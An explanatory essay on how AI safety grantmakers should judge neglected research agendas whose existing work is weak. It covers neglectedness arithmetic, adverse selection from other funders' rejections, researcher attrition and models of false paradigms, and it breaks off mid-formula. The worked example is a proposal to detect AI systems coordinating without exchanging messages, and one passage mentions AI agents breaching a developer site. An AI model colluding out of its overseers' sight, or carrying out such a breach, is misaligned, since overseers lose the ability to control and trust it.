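# How funders should handle neglected research agendas that tend to draw low-quality work

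## What the problem is and who faces it

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Charitable foundations and a few governments pay for much of the alignment research outside AI companies. Their grantmakers, the staff who decide which proposals get money, repeatedly find that some questions attract almost no funding and that the little work on them is poor. The work may be poor because the question is a bad one or because nobody has paid good researchers to try it.

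In a hypothetical case, an applicant with a doctorate in physics asks for $120,000 to spend a year studying how to tell whether two AI systems that never exchange messages are nonetheless coordinating. Almost nobody funds work on this question, and a search finds nine papers by about six people. One has an error in its main proof. Several depend on the term "tacit agreement", which each author defines differently. Another proves a result that a game theorist would consider a routine exercise. The most interesting of the nine is a long blog post with its own notation and no literature review, and no game theorist has ever cited it. The applicant's writing sample is only decent.

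Her question and the methods people use to study it form an agenda, meaning a set of research questions and methods that several people could pursue. An agenda is broader than one project or team, so a funder can turn down her project and still think well of the agenda. Her agenda does not yet have a paradigm, the shared assumptions and standards that researchers in an established science use to pick problems and judge answers. It is also speculative science, meaning research whose central claims nobody can yet test directly, which makes good and bad work hard to tell apart.

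The funder has to weigh neglectedness against yield. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem, and funders use it as a sign of how much an extra dollar would achieve. Yield is the share of spending on an agenda that produces competent work. If every project costs $120,000, the funder pays $200,000 for each competent project at a yield of 60%, and $1.2 million at a yield of 10%. Her agenda is neglected but, judging by the nine papers, its yield is low. Field-building is an attempt to raise the yield by spending on fellowships, workshops, posts and journals, which are meant to increase the number and ability of people working in an area.

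### What "low quality" can mean

The nine papers have four different faults, and a grantmaker with good general training but no experience of the agenda can spot some of these faults much more easily than others.

A grantmaker can sometimes catch wrong results by checking the proof, data or code, or by paying a specialist to do so. In speculative science, though, such a check does not show whether the proof or experiment supports a claim about future AI systems, and that claim is usually why people care about the work.

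Unclear claims are easier to detect. The grantmaker can ask two authors to state the claim and name an observation that would count against it, then compare their answers. A first impression is not enough, because a precise claim in unfamiliar vocabulary also looks vague to a newcomer.

An outsider has almost no way to tell that a correct result is trivial, because several pages of valid mathematics look like an achievement. Only someone from the adjacent field, the established discipline closest to the agenda (here game theory), can say that the result has been in textbooks for decades. Even that person can misjudge its value, because an old theorem may settle a question that people working on AI did not know how to settle.

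Last, some competent work ignores the conventions of the adjacent field. Anyone can spot the missing citations, homemade terms or publication on a blog within minutes. These faults do real damage because they put off the readers best placed to improve the agenda. But the reasoning may be sound, and a co-author from the adjacent field could fix the presentation in a few weeks. This is the least serious problem but the easiest to see, so a grantmaker who skims will tend to rank agendas by how well they follow conventions.

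Applicants have good reason to exploit this. Lightcone Commons, a grant platform that opened in 2026, warns on its website that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling high-quality grants from low-quality ones, and that even fewer are hard to game. Conventional presentation is very easy to game, because learning to write a literature review is much quicker than developing a worthwhile research idea to follow it.

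### How a weak record sustains itself

Once an agenda has a poor name, the name can keep itself true. The steps are roughly these:

1. The first papers are weak, perhaps only because of who happened to get there first.
2. Busy readers judge the agenda by those papers, since judging the question itself would take far longer. The agenda's standing falls.
3. Capable researchers, who have other offers, go elsewhere. Careful funders also leave, because the yield is low and every poor proposal costs them hours.
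4. The people who remain have either unusual conviction or no better option, and few colleagues able to catch their mistakes.
5. The next papers are weaker still, and the readers in step 2 have more evidence for their view.

By the second or third time through the loop, a careful funder who calls the work bad is right. If the funder makes a mistake, it is in concluding that the question is bad because the work is. A hopeless agenda would go through the same five steps and deserve to, so the loop alone is not a reason to fund an agenda.

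The evidence for the individual steps is mostly testimony from people inside the field. Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, complains that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition", and says that researchers who took on ambitious safety problems without success got neither riches nor praise, even from close peers. Ambitious work is not necessarily neglected, but the incentive would affect both kinds in the same way. For funders, the testimony comes from a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made small grants to individuals and new projects from 2017 until its managers decided this year to close it. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the manager writes that grantmakers rarely have deep models of any area without many years of prior experience, and so find it hard to build conviction in promising ideas that are overlooked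 or "low status". As in step 2, a funder without conviction of its own has little to go on except the agenda's standing.

Funders who do look at such an agenda also face adverse selection: what is left on offer tends to be worse than average because better-informed parties have already passed on it or left. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours tells would-be grantmakers in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that some proposals they find will have been passed over for good reasons, and that part of the job is to work out whether this happened and whether they agree. This is sound advice, but following it takes a lot of work because the reasons are rarely public.

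### Two errors and what they cost

A funder can miss a good agenda or feed a bad one.

When funders miss a good agenda, the research happens too late or not at all. Delay matters even when another funder eventually says yes. Catherine Brewer, a grantmaker at the foundation Coefficient Giving, told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and started an organisation with the foundation's seed money. Both had other offers, and Brewer thinks they probably wouldn't have started the organisation if the foundation had taken longer to decide.

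A prudent funder might once have missed AI safety as a whole. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, recalled that about ten years ago people found the foundation's interest in the subject "really weird". Redwood Research, which Coefficient helped to start, was one of the two organisations that OpenAI brought in to analyse the breach of the developer site Hugging Face by a swarm of AI agents in July 2026. But Berger chose a bet that succeeded. The interview leaves out the weird bets that failed, so we can't tell from it how often such bets succeed.

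Funding a bad agenda wastes money, but the larger loss may be researchers' time. In a reply to Braun, a commenter posting as Buck judges that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, was "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall" because of what its researchers could have done instead. Buck adds that the air of ambition around it probably made the research worse. Many researchers would dispute that judgment, and interpretability was never short of attention. But the same reasoning applies to small agendas, perhaps more strongly. If only a few dozen people could do good work on neglected alignment questions, having six of them spend three years on a dead end is a serious loss, whatever the size of the grants.

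Funding bad work is a more visible error than turning down good work, because a failed grant leaves a record, while a rejected applicant takes another job and the work never appears. A grantmaker who answers to a board or to donors therefore has a personal reason to prefer missing good agendas to funding bad ones, whichever is worse for the world. 80,000 Hours offers the usual counterargument, borrowed from venture capital, that a single big success can more than make up for the other bets. This holds if failures lose only money and the funder stops funding them. Neither condition is safe to assume when an agenda takes up scarce people and nobody has agreed on what would count as failure.

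### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, dominates AI safety philanthropy. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. According to 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its own money from Coefficient, all donors together gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, while Coefficient alone gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. One rough estimate puts all philanthropic giving to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at $1.6 billion, about three-quarters of it from Coefficient. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the foundation has conceded it holds "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots. Coefficient also looks for gaps directly.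 Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to take on "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". Neglected problems could get funding this way, but the call is for people who will launch ambitious initiatives, so it doesn't quite suit a physicist with a one-year project.

The other funders are far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, expects to give out between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. It uses the S-process, in which evaluators rank ways to spend a budget, funders choose which evaluators to follow, and software splits the cost. Lightcone Commons uses the same method but is open to any number of funders, including Tallinn and Moskovitz. Its organisers expected the first round, now decided, to pay out $15 million to $25 million, with further rounds about every three months.

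Government money comes mainly through the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and several public bodies. The first 60 grants went to people in mathematics, economics, cognitive science and other disciplines, so this funder already draws on adjacent fields.

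The LTFF's closing removes the funder that the physicist would most naturally have approached. Its managers had only about $3.7 million left, and they will distribute three-quarters of it themselves, mostly through Lightcone Commons. The rest will seed a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which will also take applications at any time from individuals without an introduction. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons for the closure, one of which is especially relevant to odd agendas. Many of the grants the author was most excited about were legally complex or risked harming the reputation of the fund's parent organisation, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and over time the author began to let those constraints influence which grants to consider. The successor has the same parent, which is working to reduce this friction.

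### Money growing faster than judgement

Much more money may become available. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that the company's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees have also pledged to give, but they cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year.

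That range covers every cause, from malaria nets to shrimp welfare. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, expects only part of it to reach AI safety, because donors wait to sell, hold money back and choose other causes. Even a small part would change the field, since 80,000 Hours puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion and thinks the same amount could arrive every year. The money could also fail to arrive if AI companies lose much of their value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading ones are to lose about 80% of theirs within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well, so the field's existing and new funding could shrink together.

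Very few people can spend this money well. In March 2026, a grantmaker who had just left Coefficient made a quick, low-confidence estimate that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Dividing $1.6 billion among them gives $27 million to $53 million each. If another $5 billion a year arrived and the workforce doubled from 60 to 120, each person would have to allocate $55 million.

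This is bad news for the physicist. A grantmaker with $50 million to place would have to make more than 400 grants the size of hers, and hers takes longer to assess than a tenth renewal for a well-known organisation. The sensible response is to make large grants to known groups, and the careless one is to lower the bar and fund whatever comes in under a neglected heading. More money therefore makes funders more likely both to miss good work and to fund bad work. Even at a smaller scale, funders already turn down good ideas for lack of attention. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that the blog's grant programme, which funded 42 of 654 applications, turned down some great ideas because the organisers could not evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable.

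80,000 Hours calls for dozens of new grantmakers, quoting Coefficient staff who say that for lack of one, millions of dollars sit in an account for another year. The departing LTFF manager thinks the largest bottleneck is the ability to notice and act on important considerations that others underrate, rather than "evaluator hours". Both may be right about different grants. Where an agenda has settled standards, a new hire can learn them and clear the queue. The physicist's agenda has no such standards, and additional generalists would have only the same nine papers to work from.

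## Working out what neglect shows

A grantmaker can learn in a few minutes that almost nobody funds the physicist's agenda, but finding out whether the nine papers are any good takes much longer. The neglect may count in the agenda's favour, or it may be a sign of adverse selection. The grantmaker can partly calculate how much each possibility should affect the decision.

### Why an empty field looks attractive

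The funder wants to know how much good one more dollar would do. Nobody can estimate that directly for alignment research, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three ratios that are easier to think about:

- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
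- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When the funder multiplies the three factors, the middle terms cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. An extra $10,000 is a 1% increase for a field that has received $1 million, but a 0.02% increase for one that has received $50 million. If the two problems are equally important and a 1% increase would solve the same share of either, the money does fifty times as much good in the smaller field.

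The essay *Against neglectedness* objects to this method because any quantity would cancel in the same way, including the number of dragons in Westeros. A commenter replied that the only reason to include the intermediate quantities is that people can estimate them more easily than the whole. The reply is fair, but the method then depends entirely on the tractability assumption that the same percentage increase in resources solves about the same share of a problem whether the field is large or small.

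Owen Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a field consists of many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with a similar number of problems in each. Suppose also that hard problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones, and that researchers solve the easiest first. Solving ten problems that cost about $100,000 each then brings as much benefit as solving ten that cost about $10,000 each, for ten times the money. Every doubling of total spending buys roughly the same benefit, so returns are logarithmic. If funders have spent x in total, the benefit is k × ln(x) for some constant k. The slope of that curve is k/x, so the value of the next dollar is proportional to 1/x.

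The rule still holds approximately when researchers choose problems somewhat inefficiently. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which researchers spread their effort evenly over all the unsolved problems. As total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal return fell by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 2 under the rule. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

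But the rule fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and Cotton-Barratt warns that it can also break down near the beginning or end of a field. The physicist's agenda is at the beginning. The rule also makes the first dollar infinitely valuable when x is zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem already receives at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise.

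### The case for many shots on goal

AE Studio, a software consultancy that moved from brain-computer interfaces into alignment research, argues for funding many neglected approaches at once. It says that researchers have explored a small part of a vast space of plausible approaches, and that the popular agendas may be local maxima, better than similar approaches but not the best overall. The company now says that talent and money concentrate on ["a handful of consensus agendas"].

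So AE Studio wants funders to take "many shots on goal", accepting that most will miss.

If m neglected approaches each have an independent chance p of being crucial to alignment, the chance that at least one of them is crucial is 1 − (1 − p)^m. With 100 approaches at 1% each, that chance is 63%. With 1,000, it is over 99%. At $1 million per approach, the first hundred would cost $100 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving plans to spend on AI safety this year. That would be a very good price for a 63% chance of finding something crucial, and the funder would not have to believe in any single agenda.

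AE Studio also suggests why good approaches might be neglected. Alignment researchers, it suggests, come mostly from mathematics and computer science and may have seen little recent cognitive science, so ideas from that field go untried regardless of merit. Its own survey of about 125 alignment researchers gives some support to the claim that the field is too narrow. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not think that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches well, or that the field was on track to solve alignment.

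The same respondents were least excited about theoretical work, where most neglected approaches are expected to fall, according to Berg and colleagues. Berg and colleagues reply that researchers may prefer evaluations and interpretability because they can show progress there sooner. That could be true, but a researcher can also think the field is missing something and still doubt every approach proposed so far.

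The 63% figure assumes that each approach has a 1% chance of success and that the approaches succeed or fail independently. AE Studio offers the 1% as an illustration, and at 0.1% the chance that at least one of the hundred approaches succeeds is less than 10%. AE Studio assumes independence for simplicity. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that other funders were right and all hundred approaches are hopeless, and a 50% chance that each independently has a 2% chance of success. The average is still 1%, but the chance of at least one success falls to 43%, and no number of further approaches can take it above 50%. Funding more approaches therefore doesn't remove the need to ask why other funders passed.

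An approach that was once neglected may no longer be. The AI Alignment Foundation, a nonprofit that AE Studio founded to support neglected approaches, now lists the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic among the funders of that work.

### When neglect misleads

If all other donors have the same values and knowledge as the funder and give wherever the next dollar does the most good, they will move money between areas until the next dollar does equal good in every area they fund. The amount already spent on each of those areas then doesn't help a new funder choose among them. Under these conditions, complete neglect is a bad sign, because an area gets no money only if even its first dollar would do less good than a dollar elsewhere.

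Real donors fall short of this, though the charity evaluator GiveWell found them closer to it than expected. According to *Broad market efficiency* (2013), GiveWell's staff became interested in 2012 in meta-research, the study of how research is done. At first they could not identify any major foundation working on it, but they found several when they looked more closely. They were also surprised that asteroid detection already had tens of millions of dollars, because the threat of impacts sounded far-fetched enough for everyone to ignore. GiveWell concluded that one or two idiosyncratic large donors can fill a gap, and that there is "no substitute for doing the legwork" of finding out who works on a problem.

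Dozens of large foundations could have noticed those causes, but only two or three of the few dozen grantmakers in AI safety may have seen a small agenda. Low funding in AI safety can easily mean that nobody has looked. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if others neglect the area for bad reasons, but thinks such reasons are common because society is inefficient at doing good.

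It helps to find a reason for the neglect that is unrelated to the agenda's merit. The LTFF's legal and reputational constraints were one such reason. Another is that AI companies have an advantage in other kinds of work. OpenAI describes itself as uniquely placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, so its absence from a pencil-and-paper question is weak evidence against the question. If a funder can't find any reason of this kind, it should give more weight to the suspicion that others know of a problem with the agenda.

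The 1/x rule also assumes that the first dollars are the most useful. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius questions this after looking into baitfish, fish stocking and the rodents that people feed to pet snakes. Seemingly nobody was working on these animal-welfare problems, so anyone who started would have to do set-up work, beginning with learning a subject that had no earlier work to build on. Saulius had at first seen this neglect as purely an advantage.

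Donny Feng argues that returns in most real cases follow an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Returns diminish from the outset when the benefits are separate and add up, as with malaria nets. They can rise when work needs a large upfront investment, when people get better with practice, or when each contribution makes earlier ones more useful. Research on a new question often has all three features. *Against neglectedness* gives the extreme case of a problem that yields almost nothing until someone completes the last part, so early and late dollars matter equally.

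80,000 Hours replies that whole problem areas normally have diminishing returns, and that rising returns, if they occur, are probably confined to very small scales. Even there, early work has value as information, because a problem nobody has tried could turn out to be easier than it looks. The reply is weaker for a small agenda, because that is the scale at which returns might rise, and the information is useful only if some funder would act on it. In the physicist's case, someone has to settle what "tacit agreement" means before anyone can compare results. A funder who pays for one year may get only the definition, while one prepared to pay for five may find the later years worth more than the first.

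Work can also exist under another name. Economists have spent decades studying how firms keep prices high without communicating, which they call tacit collusion, and some now study whether pricing algorithms do the same. A search for work on AI systems reaching "tacit agreement" could miss nearly all of it. GiveWell's staff missed meta-research partly because the money for it often came from funders who were interested in a particular field and never used the broader term.

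80,000 Hours uses the term "indirect effort" for work that helps solve a problem without targeting it directly. In its example, few institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but most progress on the problem probably comes from general biomedical research. It recommends leaving indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowering the tractability score instead, because other people will already have tried many of the promising ideas. This keeps the formula consistent only if the funder knows that the other work exists. An applicant can also make almost any agenda look neglected by defining it narrowly enough.

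*Against neglectedness* argues that neglect is such weak evidence that even a shallow investigation should outweigh it. Defenders answer that they use neglect only to decide what to investigate first. That is reasonable, provided that the funder does investigate and then gives the findings more weight than the neglect.

### Proposals that other funders turned down

A funder usually comes across an agenda through a proposal, and faces adverse selection when other funders have already seen that proposal. One grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund has described, with details disguised, why the fund turned down a number of applications, many of which later got money elsewhere.

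One academic proposed what the application called a new line of research, in an area that none of the LTFF's grantmakers knew. The grantmaker consulted a respected scientist in an adjacent field, who said that it was a common line of inquiry there. Another applicant wanted to re-examine AI safety using a discipline that had contributed little to it. An acquaintance in the general discipline, who did not know the applicant's subfield, judged that the published work lacked rigour by the discipline's usual standards. Other applicants had received an earlier LTFF grant and produced mediocre results, or had produced nothing and not explained why. Some had problems that no proposal would mention, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

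A new funder reading only the applications would have missed most of this. Some donors told another LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident the LTFF would fund them and they could do it faster. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

Other funders should learn more from some of these cases than from others. Faked data is a reason for any funder to decline. The verdict on rigour came from someone outside the subfield, and when an agenda has homemade terms and no literature reviews, such a verdict may reflect the missing conventions more than the reasoning. In another case, the grantmaker began to investigate several worrying signs in an applicant's history, then learned that another funder had already funded the applicant, apparently without the same checks. None of the worries came true. The grantmaker gives this as an example of how caution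 can do more harm than good.

Coefficient Giving tested the value of other funders' rejections on a larger scale, in biomedicine. In 2016 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited the applicants it had turned down for its Transformative Research Awards, a programme for high-risk work, to send the same proposals to the foundation, and more than half did. The foundation's reviewers read all 120 abstracts, dropped about 40% of the proposals, and spent three to four hours on each written evaluation of the rest, according to *Scientific Research Grants from the 2016 NIH Transformative Research Award RFP*. After further rounds, the foundation funded four proposals for $10.8 million.

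The foundation's reviewers found very little correlation between their judgments and the NIH's. The NIH had sent 44% of the proposals that survived their first cut, and 40% of their final 15, on to the second phase of its own review. Youngs (2017), in *Our 'Second Chance' Program for NIH Transformative Research Applicants*, adds that the share was about the same among the proposals they dropped. Youngs suspects that the two funders wanted different things, since the NIH was looking for work that would overturn paradigms and the foundation for work with the largest humanitarian benefit.

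The funders agreed more about the projects that the NIH had funded. When the foundation's reviewers scored the abstracts of those 12 projects, all 12 would have passed their first cut. The exercise also compared only the funders' opinions and didn't check them against what the research later produced. Still, a foundation that treated NIH rejection as disqualifying would have missed four projects it thought worth $10.8 million.

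Rejection is also weaker evidence of low quality when a funder has to turn down nearly everyone. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications to its Alignment Project, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Suppose there were exactly 800, and 160 of them (20%) deserved funding. A perfect reviewer who could fund only 60 would still reject 100 deserving applications along with the 640 others. A rejected application would then have a 13.5% chance of being deserving, compared with 20% before the review. Being shortlisted and then rejected could even be a good sign, so the next funder should ask how far the proposal got.

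Funders disagree about whether to tell one another why they rejected an application. The LTFF grantmaker explained that publishing the reasons can expose private information, take a lot of time, anger people and discourage others from applying. It can also lead one funder after another to copy a highly subjective judgment. Several people therefore favoured sharing reasons privately between funders, which the LTFF and one team at what is now Coefficient Giving had been doing fairly regularly for about a year.

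A critic answered that most of the objections to publishing also apply to private sharing, and some become worse, since an applicant can respond to public criticism but may never hear of a rumour. The critic thought funders should publish serious findings such as plagiarism but otherwise, with few exceptions, leave each other to form their own views. The grantmaker accepted part of this and would need a much stronger reason to pass on doubts about competence than worries about character.

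That distinction seems right for neglected agendas. Funders are most likely to misjudge competence where the work is unfamiliar, and one misjudgment shared privately could lead every funder to reject the applicant. Asking the applicant is often better than asking the other funder. Most of the NIH's rejected applicants were willing to share their proposals and the reviewers' notes. Checks take time, and one participant in the discussion thought contacting other funders was worthwhile only for grants above roughly $50,000, a threshold the physicist's $120,000 would meet.

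How much effort to spend on avoiding bad proposals also depends on how much harm they can do. Another participant imagined 100 projects, of which one gains 1,000 units of value, four lose 100 each and the rest do nothing. Funding them all gains 600. If instead two gain 1,000 each and three lose 1,000 each, funding them all loses 1,000. A year of theoretical work will usually be closer to the first case than, say, a public campaign, though a research grant can also waste scarce talent or spread a dangerous idea.

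### A constructed example

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder is comparing the physicist's agenda, which has received $1 million in total so far, with a crowded agenda that has received $50 million. Both would be equally important if they proved worthwhile, and neither does any good if not. Going by spending alone, the next dollar does 50 times as much good in the neglected agenda.

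The funder thinks the crowded agenda has a 60% chance of being worthwhile. Judging the neglected agenda by its question and ignoring its funding, the funder gives it a 20% chance. This difference alone cuts the neglected agenda's advantage from 50 to about 17.

The funder then accounts for the agenda being unfunded. Suppose that 30% of worthwhile agendas and 90% of worthless ones remain unfunded. Out of 100 agendas like this one, 20 are worthwhile and 80 are worthless, so 6 worthwhile and 72 worthless agendas remain unfunded. Only 6 of those 78, or 7.7%, are worthwhile. The advantage is now (7.7% ÷ 1) ÷ (60% ÷ 50), or about 6.4.

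Most of the apparent advantage has gone. For neglect to cancel the rest, other funders would have to leave a worthwhile agenda unfunded only about 4% of the time, which is a lot to expect of a few dozen busy people. But the remaining advantage of 6.4 applies only to the first dollars. If the funder wants to place $5 million, diminishing returns within the agenda reduce the average advantage to 2.4.

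A short investigation can change these numbers more than the neglect did. Suppose the funder pays a game theorist to spend half a day assessing the agenda, and that game theorists approve of 80% of worthwhile agendas and 20% of worthless ones. Approval raises the chance that the agenda is worthwhile from 7.7% to 25%, above the funder's starting estimate. Disapproval lowers the chance to 2% and the advantage to 1.7.

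So far the calculation treats every past dollar as if it had bought competent work, which the nine papers make hard to believe. Progress depends on the competent work done, so the x in the formula should be past spending multiplied by its yield. New money also counts only to the extent that it produces competent work. The value of the next dollar is therefore proportional to

P × (yield of new money ÷ yield of past money) ÷ x

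where P is the chance that the agenda is worthwhile and x is past spending in dollars.

Poor past work therefore does not by itself weaken the case for funding a neglected field. If only a tenth of both past and new spending produces competent work, the funder will waste nine dollars in ten, but earlier funders wasted the same share, so most of the easy problems remain unsolved. These effects cancel, and the neglected field's advantage stays at 6.4, assuming for simplicity that yield in the crowded field does not change.

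The advantage depends on whether the yield will change. If the few good researchers have already received grants and new money will be only a fifth as productive as the old, the advantage falls to 1.3, and a small error elsewhere could erase it. If the funder can attract better researchers and raise the yield fivefold, say from 10% to 50%, the advantage rises to 32. In this example, a good plan for improving the work is far more useful than another estimate of how neglected the agenda is.

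The cancellation assumes that poor work is merely useless, but poor work can also discourage the people who would have raised the yield. It may also be evidence that the question itself is bad, though the funder should consider whether the researchers were the problem before lowering P.

Rejections need a separate calculation. Suppose the funder learns that three others turned the agenda down, and that each would reject a good agenda 50% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. The starting chance that the agenda is worthwhile is again 20%. Starting from 7.7% would count the same fact twice, because the rejections are part of why the agenda has no money. If the three funders judged independently, the chance falls to 4%. If two of them copied the first, there was only one judgment, and the chance falls to 12%. The agenda's advantage over the crowded field is about 3 in the first case and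 about 10 in the second.

### What to ask about the neglect

The physicist can answer much of this. The funder should ask her who has looked at the agenda, including people who never received an application, and how far each of her applications got. If nobody has looked, the lack of money is weak evidence about the agenda. The funder should also ask an economist or game theorist what the question is called in their field, in case other funders have been paying for work on it under that name.

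Funders should next find out what each person who declined knew. A generalist who spent ten minutes on the abstract could hardly have told a good agenda from a bad one, whereas a game theorist who read the main proof could have. Two refusals should count as one if both funders consulted the same game theorist, or if each heard that the other had said no.

The funder then needs to know why others rejected the work. Suppose three funders turned the physicist down. One had run out of money, and another could not find anyone to assess the proposal, as happened with some of the ideas that ACX Grants declined. Both would have rejected even an excellent agenda, so their rejections should not change the funder's estimate of this one. The third asked a game theorist, who said that the central result was routine. That is an objection to the result, and the funder should ask the game theorist whether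 it is also an objection to the research question.

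## Finding out why the existing work is poor

A neglected agenda is worth much more if new money will buy better work than past money did. Whether it will depends on why the existing work is poor. Capable people may have left, or researchers may have no good way to test their results. They may advance their careers by producing work whether or not it is true. They may lack supervisors and colleagues. The question may also have no good answer. Several of these causes can operate at once, and each calls for a different grant.

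### Capable people leave

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes how a field can lose the people working on its hardest problems without anyone making an obvious mistake. In his example, Alice and Bob are new researchers on short grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when its overseers can't check. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. After a few months Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to AI governance. Bob has some toy results to show and feels that he is making progress, so he carries on and his funder keeps paying, although nobody knows whether the results matter.

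Even a moderate difference in renewal rates can soon leave nobody working on the harder problem. Suppose ten people start on a hard problem and ten on an easy one, and each year 30% of the first group and 80% of the second continue. After three years, about five people still work on the easy problem, and most likely nobody works on the hard one. A funder who reads the field's output will see only work like Bob's. Wentworth points out that this would happen even if the easy problem were the right one to work on, so the outcome isn't evidence of which problem matters more.

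He also thinks that newcomers who stay tend to avoid the hard part of a problem. When they see no way to begin on it, they switch to an easier version and justify the switch afterwards.

Many readers disagreed. One commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* thought researchers like Alice may simply be stopping at the first apparent hurdle. Another guessed that sticking with doomed approaches had harmed alignment as much as retreating to easy ones, and pointed to leading agendas of 2018 that had made little progress since. On that view, Alice was right to leave, and more people should have done the same.

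The funder can find out by asking the people who left. If their work was better than what came after, and they would return for a longer grant, losing them is probably part of the problem and money can bring them back. If they left because they found a reason the question can't be answered, the funder should hear that reason before paying anyone else. Alice may have learned more about her problem than anyone still working on it, but nobody paid her to write it down. At the physicist's rate of $120,000 a year, a month of her time would cost $10,000.

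### How weak work crowds out good work

Departures may also harm the researchers who remain. In *The Median Researcher Problem*, Wentworth argues that roughly average researchers, not the best ones, determine which ideas spread through a field. Before psychology's replication crisis, when many published findings failed on repetition, bad studies spread because the average psychologist could not recognise bad statistics, although the best could.

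Some commenters replied that influence is far more concentrated than this, or that heads of laboratories matter more than the average researcher. Another observed that average engineers copy the best ones, because anyone can see whose machine works. The argument is therefore most plausible where good work is hard to recognise, as in speculative science.

A funder can raise the average quality of researchers more in a small agenda than in a large one. The nine papers have about six authors. Even if all six were weak, bringing in seven competent people, at a total cost of $840,000 a year, would make the median researcher competent. No funder could bring in enough people to do the same in psychology.

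Wentworth had made a related argument a year earlier, in the comments on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023). He expected that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, useless projects would make up more than 90% of the field. He thought a little bad research did little harm, but a large amount would stop good researchers from finding one another, and newcomers would learn from the bad work. Outsiders who consulted an expert at random would usually get bad advice. He compared this to a folk tale in which a farmer ties a ribbon around the tree where a leprechaun's gold is buried, then returns with a shovel to find a ribbon on every tree in the forest.

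One commenter asked whether he had more than anecdotal evidence, and proposed a simpler account in which a field's quality depends mainly on how much feedback researchers get from reality, the early field-building that determines who joins, and the number of secure paid posts. France has many such posts, all publicly funded, and had won 13 of 66 Fields Medals in mathematics, against 15 for the United States. Someone else objected that alignment papers are much harder to check than mathematics.

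Neither side had data on alignment. They agree on more than their tone suggests. Wentworth accepts that cancer research kept progressing despite much poor work, because clinical trials eventually showed which treatments helped. They disagree about what happens in fields that have no such trials.

The physicist's agenda has only nine papers, so the volume of bad work can't be its problem. A competent newcomer could read them all in a week and find whatever is good in them. But the risk of creating that problem is a reason not to respond to the agenda's neglect with a large open call, which could produce ninety more papers before anyone knows how to tell which are good.

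### Results that nobody can test well

If results are hard to test, good researchers can stay in a field and still lose the argument. In *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, the economists Akerlof and Michaillat (2018) model when this happens.

In the model, two paradigms compete. One, called Better, describes the world more accurately than the other, called Worse, but nobody in the model knows which is which. Each tenured scientist follows one paradigm for life and trains students who follow it too. When a student comes up for tenure, a randomly chosen tenured scientist decides whether to grant it, and students who fail leave academia. Followers of Better do better research on average, but luck and skill also affect its quality, so evaluators make mistakes.

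An unbiased evaluator rejects a Better candidate with probability α and accepts a Worse one with probability β. The field's power is 1 − β, the chance that an unbiased evaluator rejects a Worse candidate. Evaluators also favour their own side by an amount ε:

| | Better evaluator | Worse evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rejecting a Better candidate | (1 − ε)α | (1 + ε)α |
| Chance of accepting a Worse candidate | (1 − ε)β | (1 + ε)β |

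Worse takes over if two things are true. Power must be less than α + ε/(1 + ε), and Better's share of tenured scientists must start below

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) ÷ ((α + β) × ε)]

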